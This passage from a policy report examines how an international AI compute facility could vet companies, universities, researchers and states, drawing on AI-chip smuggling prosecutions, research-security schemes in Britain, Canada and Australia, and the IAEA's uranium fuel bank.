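In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with using a Tampa company, Janford Realtor, to buy restricted Nvidia chips for China. According to the indictment, the company never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that it helped send 400 A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that agents stopped two later shipments of newer chips.

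An officer could have identified this case through a desk review. A property company has no evident use for 400 AI chips, and the officer could have asked for its broker's licence and a list of recent sales. The prosecutors also describe US$3.89 million in wire transfers from China, which would have appeared on the company's bank statements. She could not have learned where the chips would end up, because the defendants allegedly lied about the destination.

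This case is much smaller than Megaspeed, but it would still matter under a strict cap. An A100 can perform about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 400 of them could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, more than Scher and colleagues' ceiling for a training run.

### The Supermicro orders

The buyer in the next case was a company in Southeast Asia, but the alleged organisers worked for the seller. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), along with a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Fox News reports that Liaw and Chang allegedly directed the Southeast Asian company's executives to order servers as if for their own use. According to court papers that UNB summarises, the orders were worth US$2.5 billion, and at least US$510 million worth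 of servers went on to China. Press accounts often give the larger figure as the size of the smuggling scheme.

Only Sun's part has been settled in court. He pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to break export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Patel writes that Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described Chang as a fugitive. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, says the alleged conduct violated its policies, and it has cut ties with all three men.

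An officer reviewing the application would have had a purchase order, the buyer's statement that the servers were for its own use, and supporting papers that prosecutors say were partly fabricated. Since papers from the applicant would have been little help, she would have needed to ask the buyer's landlord, electricity supplier and customers whether it could use US$2.5 billion worth of servers. A visit might not have settled the matter either. The indictment alleges that Sun helped set up dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Surveillance footage allegedly shows him and another man using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the dummies.

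A facility employee whose job is to bring in users from a region might also coach an applicant through the questions, out of friendliness or for money. The people who recruit applicants should therefore have no say in vetting them, and the officer should ask each applicant who helped with the form.

### Six tests and what honest firms can show

BIS gave chip exporters a list of warning signs in May 2025. It told them to check, among other things, when a new customer was set up, who owned it, and whether the data centre had the infrastructure to run the chips. It also treated a customer as suspicious if it had received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. A facility couldn't use that test, because most AI start-ups were founded after that date. When the chips never leave the facility, asking about infrastructure is also less useful than asking about staff and data.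 The tests below are inferences from the guidance and the three cases.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A new company with a large request | The founders left a university or a larger firm to pursue one idea | Their earlier work, and results from smaller runs |
| Money from an unclear source | A foreign investor, or a customer who pays in advance | The signed agreement and the bank's record of the transfer |
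| An earlier business that doesn't fit | The company changed direction | Board minutes, product history and the names of early customers |
| An address or officers in common with other firms | A shared office, or a professional company secretary | The lease, and a list of the officers' other companies |
| No technical staff | Two founders who use contractors | Contracts, payroll records, and an interview with whoever will run the jobs |
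| No plausible need for the compute | A product that the company hasn't announced | A calculation of the amount, a description of the data, and a small trial run |

A new company usually has a shared address, few employees and no audited accounts. The officer shouldn't count its age and these three traits as four separate warnings, because the traits follow from its age. Unexplained money and an unexplained need for compute deserve more weight, because being new doesn't cause either of them.

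Legitimate companies also move into AI from other businesses, so a change of business is weaker evidence of a front company than it may seem. CoreWeave, one of the largest American AI cloud companies, began by mining cryptocurrency. A game developer that moves into AI may already own graphics chips and employ people who can program them. A property company could also have a good reason, such as building a model to value houses, but it would then have sales data and someone who knows how to train a model.

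The officer can check the need for compute with arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the operations in a training run at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it learns from). Suppose a company asks for 5 × 10²² operations, about 35,000 H100-hours, to train a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The final run needs

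6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

Even at four times that amount, the top of Egan and Heim's range for a whole project, the company would need 2.4 × 10²¹, about a twentieth of what it requested. It may have a good reason, such as a plan to compare thirty designs. If it can't explain the number, the officer could grant the smaller amount and invite the company to come back with results.

A specialist who interviews the applicant to confirm identity could also ask whoever will run the jobs how they chose the model's size and what went wrong in their last experiment. A well-funded front can supply a real expert, though, so the interviewer should also ask who pays the expert's salary and who decides what they work on.

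Suppose two companies in Kuala Lumpur apply in the same week. Each is eight months old, has one director, shares an address with forty other firms and wants 40,000 chip-hours. The officer asks both for the same evidence. One sends an investment agreement, payroll records for five people and logs of a failed training run on a smaller cluster. The other replies that it has two engineers on loan from a company it won't name, citing a confidentiality agreement. Such agreements are common, so the officer offers to take the name in confidence or to hear from the engineers' employer directly. If the applicant refuses both options, the officer should reject the application, because she can't tell who would direct the work.

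### Following the money

To check the source of funds, the officer starts with the account that will pay for the compute and traces the money backwards. She asks how it got into that account, then how the sender came to have it, and stops at a source she can confirm independently, such as a grant, an investment round or the sale of a house. A bank balance alone proves very little. If a consulting firm sent the applicant US$500,000 a week before the application, under a one-page contract that describes no work, the officer should find out who pays the consulting firm.

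This check would probably be weaker at the facility than in the chip trade. Megaspeed needed billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and its accounts show that this strained its finances. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the largest lawful training run would take about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost US$1.4 million at an assumed price of US$2 an hour. A large company or a government could pass that sum through a front fairly easily. If the facility gave compute away, there would be no payment to trace.

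The officer should ask for the whole project's budget. Five engineers can cost several hundred thousand dollars a year in many countries, and somebody has to pay them, rent the office and buy the data. A founder living on savings can provide evidence of them. Start-ups in countries with unreliable banks may have to rely on cash or on relatives abroad, so the officer should accept letters and tax records where bank records don't exist, and perhaps begin with a smaller compute allotment.

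The reviewer should also ask whether any supplier, bank or cloud company has ever refused to serve the applicant. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months before BIS put the company on a public list. An honest applicant that was refused for a trivial reason can explain it. If the applicant lies, the facility has a clear ground for closing the account later, without having to prove who controlled the applicant.

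### Brokers and resellers

Brokers and resellers are ordinary businesses, and many companies buy servers through them. They complicate vetting because the officer checks the identity, owners and finances of a party that won't use the compute.

Small orders can pass through front companies and intermediaries almost unnoticed. C4ADS found that between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth US$1.7 million, through companies without credentials. The chips were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, averaging about US$270,000 each. It considers both counts almost certainly too low because they include only chips named in public records.

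An intermediary can also be an established firm. 3DTested's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* describes a case in which prosecutors say the defendants planned to order more than US$170 million of servers. Their messages allegedly discuss finding clients to "act as pass through partner for customers in China". A 20-year-old engineering company in that role would have real accounts and staff and its own building, and would pass most of the tests in the table. The officer could catch it only by asking why an engineering company with that order book needs so much computing.

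The simplest rule is that whoever will use the compute must apply in their own name. A broker could help a small laboratory fill in the form but would get no account. The applicant should disclose the broker's fee, because a broker who earns a percentage of the hours granted has a reason to exaggerate how many the laboratory needs.

Some companies need an account to serve their own customers. For example, a firm might analyse medical scans for 60 clinics, and it would be absurd to vet every clinic. The facility could decide which customers to vet based on how much control they have over the computing. If customers send in scans and get reports back, the firm is the user. If a customer can choose what code runs, or can take a trained model away, that customer is an end user and has to apply too. A reseller of plain computing time would then have to send all its customers to the facility for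 vetting, and each customer's hours would count against that customer's own allowance. The facility should do these checks itself, because the reseller makes money from each customer it approves.

The medical firm should also report each quarter what share of its computing each customer uses. If one clinic's share rises from 2 percent to 90 percent, the officer should find out what that clinic is doing and who owns it.

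## Judging the state ties of universities and researchers

Ownership checks are useful for companies because most have private owners, so a government owner stands out. State ownership is normal for universities. The Technical University of Munich belongs to the state of Bavaria, and Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, belongs to the Chinese state, so any test of state ownership gives both the same result. Such a test also misses military ties at private universities such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the US Defense Department funds.

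The officer has to find out whether a university takes defence money, shares laboratories with the armed forces or answers to a defence ministry, and what posts its researchers hold elsewhere. These ties can vary a great deal within one institution. A university with 40,000 students may have a single laboratory that works on torpedoes, and researchers in other departments may not know about it.

### From public funding to military control

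No precedent puts all these ties on one scale. The scale below is inferred from the kinds of evidence that governments and researchers already use.

| Grade | What the tie consists of | Evidence | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | The state pays for teaching and research, and may appoint the rector | Charter and annual budget | Nothing more |
| Defence projects | Some groups have grants or contracts from a defence ministry or an arms maker | Contract awards, grant databases, acknowledgements in papers | Asks whether the applicant's group is one of them |
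| Joint defence laboratory | The university and a defence body run a laboratory together | The founding agreement, security licences, staff lists | Enhanced checks on its members and anyone who shares code or data with them |
| Defence supervision | A defence ministry or arms-industry agency approves the budget or picks the university's leaders | Charter and appointment notices | Enhanced checks on every group, which must show that its project is separate |
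| Military control | The university is part of the armed forces or an intelligence service | Chain of command, staff with military ranks | Treats the request as one from the armed forces |

Defence projects are common at civilian universities, and many produce openly published work in mathematics or medicine, so one group's army grant is weak evidence about another group. Contract awards are better evidence than reputation because they name the buyer and the winner. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, used them to study who supplies AI to China's military. Eleven of the top fifteen organisations on its list were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. Secret contracts don't appear in such records, so finding no contracts proves little about a university with security licences.

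A university can also have ties to armed forces that are rivals of each other. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, examined research funded by the Defense Department that also involved Chinese partners with military connections. In August 2026 the department ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign ties, according to Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* (2026). An officer should record the ties to both sides, since each will worry some member of the facility.

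The name of a supervising ministry can mislead. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises Harbin Institute of Technology and oversees the agency in charge of the defence industry, but it also regulates telephone networks. The officer should find out which part of the ministry approves the university's budget and whether it sets research targets.

Personal appointments need their own entry in the file, because a researcher can have closer ties to the state than her employer does. A professor at an ordinary public university may spend every Friday at a naval institute. The officer can ask for all posts from the past five years, paid or unpaid, and compare them with the affiliations listed on the professor's papers. A current salaried post deserves much more weight than an honorary title from 2009.

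### Who bought restricted chips in China

C4ADS concluded in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that most of the Chinese universities and institutes in its count of restricted chip purchases had ties to the government and the defence industry. The ties in its four examples vary in strength.

| Buyer | Stated purpose | Tie that C4ADS reports | Grade it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
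| Peking University Health Science Centre | Medical AI | The university's "indirect ties" to the defence industry | Public funding, with possible defence projects elsewhere in the university |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Managing communications | A state institute under the industry ministry | Public funding, unless the ministry's defence side directs the work |
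| Shanghai Maritime University (tender only) | Remote control of a container terminal | It has supplied a ship-design institute that a state defence manufacturer ultimately owns | Defence projects |
| Minzu University of China | Smart classrooms | None to the armed forces; C4ADS worries about facial recognition and the treatment of minorities | Public funding, with a serious question about use |

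C4ADS shows convincingly that restricted hardware reaches Chinese institutions, but none of these four examples shows a military use. An officer who read only the summary might treat a hospital the same as a missile laboratory.

Other purchases point to closer ties. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* summarises a Reuters investigation that found four universities with such servers, two of them known for military research. Harbin Institute of Technology bought a system with eight A100 chips in July 2025. At 40 percent of their rated speed, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. A request for that much compute would be only standard tier at the facility, but the university would face enhanced checks because the industry ministry supervises it. C4ADS (2024) searched more than 100,000 procurement documents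 and found 12 state-affiliated buyers, some of which were already on the Entity List.

Universities like these may also apply to rent compute from a facility. The OECD's *Chinese Military-Affiliated Institutions Seek Advanced Nvidia AI Chips Despite Export Controls* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that several defence-linked universities have tried to buy or rent advanced chips.

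### Britain's clearance for foreign researchers

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) screens individuals, requiring many foreign students and researchers to get a certificate before postgraduate study or research in subjects that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. The Foreign Office (FCDO) guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan, Singapore and every EU member. It also exempts dual nationals who travel on a passport from one of those countries. An Iranian chemist therefore needs a certificate unless they also have a German passport and a visa linked to it.

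Applicants describe their studies, jobs, publications, funding and proposed research, and explain any gaps in employment. They name two referees, ideally people they have known for more than three years. Officials compare all this with academic and official records, and treat unexplained inconsistencies as false information, which leads to refusal. The Information Rights Tribunal noted in one decision that a Denials Committee handles the harder cases and that nationality may be relevant.

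A student needs a new certificate if the supervisor or course content changes, and a researcher needs one if the employer, job title or project scope changes. A facility could copy this rule almost word for word. Honest applicants can easily report these changes, and a civilian project might become a military one when they occur.

Refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020, 951 in 2021 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Technology Times' *Scientists students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023), which retells a Guardian report. Part of the increase comes from checking more people, because the government added researchers to the scheme in 2021. The 2022 refusals were about 2 percent of 50,000 applications. The Foreign Office put the share at about 3 percent for 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). These figures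 don't measure how many of the people refused would have passed anything to an army.

The Foreign Office aims to decide within 30 working days and says it does so in 98 percent of cases. A minister said in a January 2026 debate that there are about 35,000 applications a year (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so about 700 applicants a year wait longer. The MP Wendy Chamberlain described delays of up to six months and said that a tenth of the ATAS students at the University of St Andrews had their start dates affected, far more than the 2 percent of cases that officially miss the target. Both figures could be right, because a decision in week six can meet the target and still come after term begins. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* attributes some of the delay to a shortage of experts who can judge how a subject bears on national security.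 It also quotes a professor who found the list of subjects arbitrary because it includes computer science but not statistics.

The minister defended the scheme by saying, "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered". This is a good reason not to let a student start early. A facility could make the wait less disruptive by granting a small compute allowance in the meantime.

ATAS is hard to judge because the government refuses to publish results by country on national security grounds, as a written answer on Parallel Parliament confirms. Slashdot's *1,100 Scientists and Students Barred From UK Amid China Crackdown* quotes the Guardian's finding that Chinese academics were most of those refused at leading universities that supplied data, including Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College. This could reflect bias, a real difference in risk, or a large number of Chinese applicants,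 and only the unpublished totals could show which. According to the FCDO privacy notice, the Foreign Office may share applicants' data with foreign governments and keeps it for 20 years. If an international facility shared data this way, information about one member's scientists could end up in another member's security files.

ATAS also does little about hidden funders. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued a public alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that more than 100 UK-linked academics had worked on projects, some of them on AI, that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the institute. China rejects the allegation, according to Stan's *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (2026). Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research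 collaboration* (2026) says that the institute also uses another name. It adds that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations and that the ultimate source of a foreign partner's money is very hard to trace.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) screens some foreign students and researchers coming to the country, so it would not have exposed a funder behind a Chinese partner university. The government does not plan to change the scheme in response and leaves due diligence on collaborations to universities, according to UK Parliament's *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026). A facility should ask each project team where its partners get their money, though the team and its partners may not know.

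### Canada's named research organisations

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern uses a list of sensitive research areas and a list of organisations connected to military, defence or state security bodies. The University of Waterloo puts the number of organisations at 103, and OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON*, a database entry, places them in China, Iran and Russia. The Government of Canada says federal agencies won't fund a project that advances a sensitive area if any researcher involved is affiliated with a named organisation or receives money or in-kind support from one. A researcher with such an affiliation could still get a grant for a project outside the sensitive areas, such as one in history.

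According to the University of British Columbia's *Now that You've Been Funded* (2025), researchers are affiliated with a named organisation if they have a job or appointment there, conduct research there, or receive funding or in-kind support from it. Foreign talent programmes, which pay scientists to work with another country, matter only if they lead to an affiliation with a named organisation or support from one, according to the University of Calgary's *STRAC FAQ* (2024). Named researchers sign a statement that they comply. Graduate students don't have to sign, but the University of Toronto's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC) Policy* states that they must also comply. At a compute facility, everyone with an account should sign, because doctoral students often run the jobs.

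An applicant can read the Canadian list and tell whether it affects her, which is a large advantage over ATAS. But the list covers only bodies that the government has already identified. Which bodies a list includes also depends on its purpose. According to a Government of Canada (2024) briefing note, the Wuhan Institute of Virology is on a US sanctions list but not on the Canadian list, because the US acted over a separate issue and Canada's public health agency would already regulate work with such a laboratory.

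There is little evidence about the policy's results. It applies to funding calls from 1 May 2024, and the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* came too early to include its effects. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* gives some figures for an older Canadian scheme for research partnerships. In the scheme's 2021–2023 pilot, 3.2 percent of applications went to a deeper security review, and reviewers judged the risks too great to mitigate in 68 percent of those, or about 2 percent of all applications. By mid-2025 only four proposals had been rejected, which the newsletter attributes to better compliance. But it reports that early-career staff sometimes avoid foreign collaborations or student hires because they misunderstand the rules. Fewer rejections could therefore mean that researchers have become more careful,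 or that some have stopped proposing partnerships.

### The tracker of Chinese defence universities

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019. The tracker covers about a hundred civilian universities, as well as military and security institutions, and rates their risk from low to very high. ASPI's researchers looked at public evidence such as defence laboratories, security licences, supervising agencies, fields of defence research and allegations of espionage. An officer would need roughly the same evidence to assign the grades above, and the tracker saves her weeks of work in Chinese-language sources.

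Critics object to the tracker's funding, some of which came from the US State Department, and to its practice of rating whole universities. The funding is a reason to check the sources behind an entry, but not to dismiss it. The second objection is more serious, because one busy defence laboratory can give a large university a high rating that also applies to its medical school. C4ADS relied on the tracker when it mentioned Peking University's "indirect ties" alongside a purchase for medical AI. Because the tracker depends on what universities publish, it may also give lower ratings to those that have learned to hide their defence work. It covers only China, so a facility that relied on it would examine Chinese universities closely but barely check those elsewhere.

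People also use the tracker to judge individuals. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, compared it with public information about researchers in seven ATAS subjects. The society found hundreds at British universities whose ties to military-linked Chinese universities would bar them from almost all postgraduate study in the United States. It did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Where someone studied at 19 is weak evidence of whom she works for at 30, especially in a country where entrance exams largely decide which university a student attends. The officer should use the tracker to find questions about an applicant's current laboratory, then look for newer evidence about it.

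### User rules at national AI computing programmes

Public supercomputing programmes already decide who may use their chips, and they rely more on location and employment than on security screening. The UK's AI Research Resource gives UK-based researchers time on machines such as Isambard-AI. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call from the British research funding agency UKRI, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours. The project lead's contract with an eligible organisation must last longer than the project, and each team member needs an official email address that identifies them by name. Under UKRI's "trusted research" principles, projects should carry out due diligence on British and foreign partners.

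A larger call offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AI open access call*. The upper limit would allow about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice Scher and colleagues' ceiling for a training run. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* required applicants to list everyone who would use the machine and fill in a section on trusted research, which assessors did not score. Not scoring it is sensible, since a strong proposal shouldn't make up for a hidden military partner. But the published calls describe no separate security investigation of the team, so much depends on how well each university checks its own partners.

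In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) asked for the citizenship of every team member who needed an account. The NAIRR Pilot instructions give the reason that some of the computers are at federal facilities with restrictions. The pilot was generally open to US-based researchers and had no programme-wide citizenship requirement, so citizenship could affect which machine a team used without determining whether it got any compute. An international facility could avoid most of this problem by not placing its chips at sites with such restrictions.

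ACCESS, an American programme that allocates time on research computers, has more explicit rules about foreigners. A researcher abroad can get an account only through a US-based project leader who has a substantive role and does not act as a front for them. Foreign collaborators must not appear on certain lists, including the Entity List and two Defense Department lists. ACCESS also excludes scientists with no institution, even those in the United States.

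The US and the UK both welcome applicants with ties to their own defence sectors. US military academies can apply to ACCESS like any other college, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) made defence and national security one of four priority areas. This is consistent with the purpose of a national programme, which includes serving its own country. A shared facility would have to grade the US Naval Academy and China's National University of Defense Technology the same way, or its members would soon stop trusting the grades.

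### The dispute over nationality

Security officials who want to consider nationality point to what a government can demand of its citizens. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. On this view, even an honest scientist may be a risk, because she may be unable to refuse a request for help. In a 2022 joint address with the head of the FBI, the head of MI5 warned that anyone in advanced research probably has know-how that interests the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that US universities each year admit thousands of Chinese nationals who have academic ties to the military and defence industry. It criticises the Biden administration for failing to enforce a 2020 order against students with such links. Even this hard-line position considers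 affiliation as well as nationality, since the order combines the two.

Chinese citizens do have a legal duty to help the state, but that duty applies to more than a billion people, and the state will never call on most of them. Whether the state can put pressure on a particular person matters more. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for 20 years may be harder to pressure than a naturalised Canadian whose parents live in Shanghai. American and British agencies can also compel people and companies to help them in some circumstances. A facility that excluded applicants because their government might compel them would have trouble explaining why it applied that rule to only one country.

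Critics of nationality screening often cite the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended in February 2022. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, of whom 130, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by late 2021. Some of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial, so the low conviction figure is weaker evidence against the initiative than it appears. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many cases against academics accused them of failing to disclose ties on forms rather than of stealing secrets. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over such omissions in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

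The effects went far beyond the defendants. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and some who had thought about leaving may never do so. Still, an international facility depends on scientists disclosing their ties, and they will disclose less if they expect an honest answer to end their careers.

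Nationality is also an inefficient filter. Suppose 10,000 citizens of one country apply, and 20 of them intend to pass models to its army. Enhanced checks on all of them would cover 500 people for each disguised applicant. If 15 of the 20 have a discoverable tie to a defence laboratory or a defence-supervised university, as do 300 honest applicants, then checking only people with such ties means 315 files, or 21 for each disguised applicant among them. The officers can spend about 32 times as long on each file, but five of the 20 escape enhanced checks. If the army hides its ties better and only two are discoverable, 18 escape. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the case for dropping nationality depends on how well the officers can find affiliations.

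### Judging the affiliation and the project

A facility could record citizenship for identity checks and any national quotas, but leave it out of the risk grade. The officer would combine the grade of the applicant's closest state tie with the sensitivity of the project. A member of a joint defence laboratory might need only a fixed list of users and recipients to model crop diseases, but would need a full investigation to work on drone guidance. A sensitive project would move a request up a tier even for a group with ordinary public funding.

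Australia has tried something similar with grant applications. Packham (2021) reported in *China fears spark grant knockbacks* that security agencies gave 18 applications additional checks and that the education minister blocked five of them in December 2020. Checking so few applications lets specialists read each one properly. The numbers don't show whether the five were dangerous or whether the agencies missed others that were.

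This approach helps applicants because they can resign from a post or drop a partner but can't change where they were born. It also identifies people whom a nationality rule would miss, such as a Belgian professor with a paid chair at a Russian naval institute. But it would not end the fear of collaboration. Canada's policy is based on affiliation, and young academics there still hesitate to collaborate. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) describes a British report that found academics critical of heightened security measures in general. A facility could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples and telling researchers, before they apply, how it would grade a planned partnership.

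The method's weakest point is that it depends on disclosure. An applicant can leave a position off a form, and a funder can use a second name, as MI5 says the Chinese institute did. The officer should compare each statement with papers, contract awards and staff pages. If a tie is missing from the form, she should first rule out an innocent omission, because universities sometimes keep former visitors on their websites for years. She should treat a concealed tie more seriously than the same tie declared.

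### A student with a military co-author

Suppose a doctoral student at a civilian university in Chengdu asks for 20,000 chip-hours, a standard-tier request. She wants to train a model that sharpens satellite images so that rescue teams can map floods. One of her three papers has a co-author at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military.

She would be treated very differently under each precedent. To do this research in Britain, she would need an ATAS certificate and would have to list the paper, but there is no published rule on how much it counts. In Canada, one past paper would not make her an affiliate of her co-author's university, which is on the named list. However, the Government of Canada includes publications among a project's activities, so a funded project could lose its grant if it added him as an author on its next paper. ACCESS might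 give her an account under an American project leader but would refuse one to her co-author, whose university is on the Entity List. An officer could learn a good deal about the co-author's employer from the ASPI tracker, but nothing about what the two of them did together.

The officer grades the student's own university and finds only public funding. She then asks the student who paid for the joint paper, what the co-author contributed, whether they still work together and who will receive the new model. The paper's acknowledgements and the history of its code can confirm much of what the student says. The officer also asks to see the scholarship contract, because some scholarships require the student to work for the sponsor after graduation.

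In one version of the case, the co-author is a former classmate who supplied a statistical test two years ago and hasn't worked on the code since. The paper lists a civilian grant. The officer admits the student on standard-tier terms, and she agrees to report any new work with him. Refusing her over this paper would punish her for a normal academic contact and would barely affect the army.

In the other version, the co-author changed the code last week, and the paper credits an army laboratory for the images. The sharpened pictures could show ships as well as floods. The laboratory may therefore be an end user, so it would have to apply in its own name and follow whatever process the treaty provides for armed forces. The student could still get compute for a separate flood project if it used civilian images and her own code, and if the co-author had no account or early access.

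Both versions become harder if she plans to publish the finished model, because anyone could then download it, including the army laboratory, and a list of approved recipients would have no effect. Many programmes encourage openness, and the NAIRR pilot required all project results to be open and publishable. The officer would have to decide whether the model is safe to release to everyone. If it is, the co-author's employer matters much less.

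## Vetting states and agreeing whose blacklists count

The vetting officer has to ask a government different questions from those she asks a company. She doesn't need to confirm that a state exists or find out who owns it. If the facility merged all accounts with the same ultimate parent, it would treat the French health ministry and the French navy as one applicant, because both belong to the French state.

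### What a government has to show

Suppose a science ministry asks for 400,000 chip-hours, about 5.7 × 10²³ operations, to train a weather model. The officer first checks that the state belongs to the treaty and has declared its chips, and reads the inspectors' latest conclusions. These checks matter even if the weather model is genuine, because time at the facility may free the country's own machines for work it wants to hide, which vetting the ministry would not reveal.

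Belfield's scheme for chip imports is stricter. Before a state could import chips, an international agency would have to certify that the state regulates its own AI developers, for instance by making them give notice of very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. If a shared facility required this certificate for access, it would shut out many poor countries that have no AI regulator because they have no AI industry. The facility could instead require it only from states that want an enhanced-tier allotment.

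The officer then checks which agency is applying. An agency's name may not show that it is part of the military. In Italy, for example, the air force has long run the national weather service. So she asks who directs the agency, who pays its staff and whether the armed forces receive its products before anyone else. A military weather service can still train a civilian forecasting model, but the treaty's rules for armed forces would apply to it.

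The ministry might also divide its hours among two universities, a river authority and a contractor, and each of these users should go through the checks for its own tier. The officer also needs the national total, because twelve agencies of one government could each ask for 9 × 10²² operations and stay in the standard tier, while their requests together came to 1.08 × 10²⁴, just over Scher and colleagues' ceiling for a training run. Each country could have a single office that files all its government's requests and is answerable for the total.

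Finally, the state promises not to pass the model or its compute hours to anyone it hasn't named. A science minister can't make that promise alone, because she has no authority over the army and a later government could order her ministry to hand the model over. The promise should come from someone who can bind the whole state, normally the head of government or the foreign minister. It should also include a penalty the facility can impose by itself, such as a smaller allotment for every agency in the country.

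### The uranium bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs a store of low-enriched uranium for states that can't get reactor fuel any other way, and it supplies them on conditions fixed in advance. The store is at a plant in Kazakhstan and holds 90 tonnes, which the IAEA says would make enough fuel to power a large city for three years.

The IAEA lists five criteria for a request:

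- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
- The state can't get the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The agency's latest report on safeguards, its system of nuclear inspections, concludes that the state has not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The agency's Board of Governors has no issue about the state's safeguards under consideration.
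- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the uranium it receives.

The agency's Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board has already approved the criteria, so its 35 members don't vote on each request. Much of the evidence exists before anyone applies, because inspectors reach conclusions every year for other reasons. A compute facility could copy both features.

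The compliance test covers only declared material. NTI, the American non-profit that offered the first $50 million for the bank, notes that a state needn't have signed an Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. The equivalent for compute would be a finding that a state's declared chips are where they should be, which would not rule out undeclared chips elsewhere. The fourth criterion is too broad, because even an unproven issue before the Board counts against a state. Rivals could therefore block a request by keeping a complaint open. A compute facility could let an open complaint delay a request for, say, six months, after which the inspectors would have to reach a finding or drop the complaint.

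A state that gets the uranium pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and not for any military purpose. It may not enrich, reprocess or pass on the uranium unless the agency agrees, and safeguards apply at all times. Similar limits on an AI model would be much harder to check, because inspectors can weigh and count uranium for as long as it exists, while anyone can copy a model in minutes.

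The fuel bank's eligibility criteria became stricter during negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) noted that an early draft required safeguards only on the uranium supplied, which would have let in nuclear-weapon states and states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The final text required safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities. Horner explains in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that this made India ineligible, yet India voted for the bank and said it would like to be a supplier. The Board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one member absent.

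India could be generous because it didn't need the fuel. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which also lack comprehensive agreements, didn't need it either. The United States and China would probably be among a compute facility's heaviest users, or at least among the states that care most about who else uses it. Criteria that suit small customers of a backup fuel store may not survive negotiation between two states that both want access.

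Developing countries feared that the bank would take away their right to enrich their own uranium. Horner reports that the plan's drafters responded by stating explicitly that states can use the bank without giving up a national fuel cycle. A facility attached to a global compute cap couldn't offer that assurance, because members would be giving up the right to build their own large clusters. They would have a stronger claim to fair treatment than a uranium customer does, and more reason to distrust any criterion that could be used for political ends.

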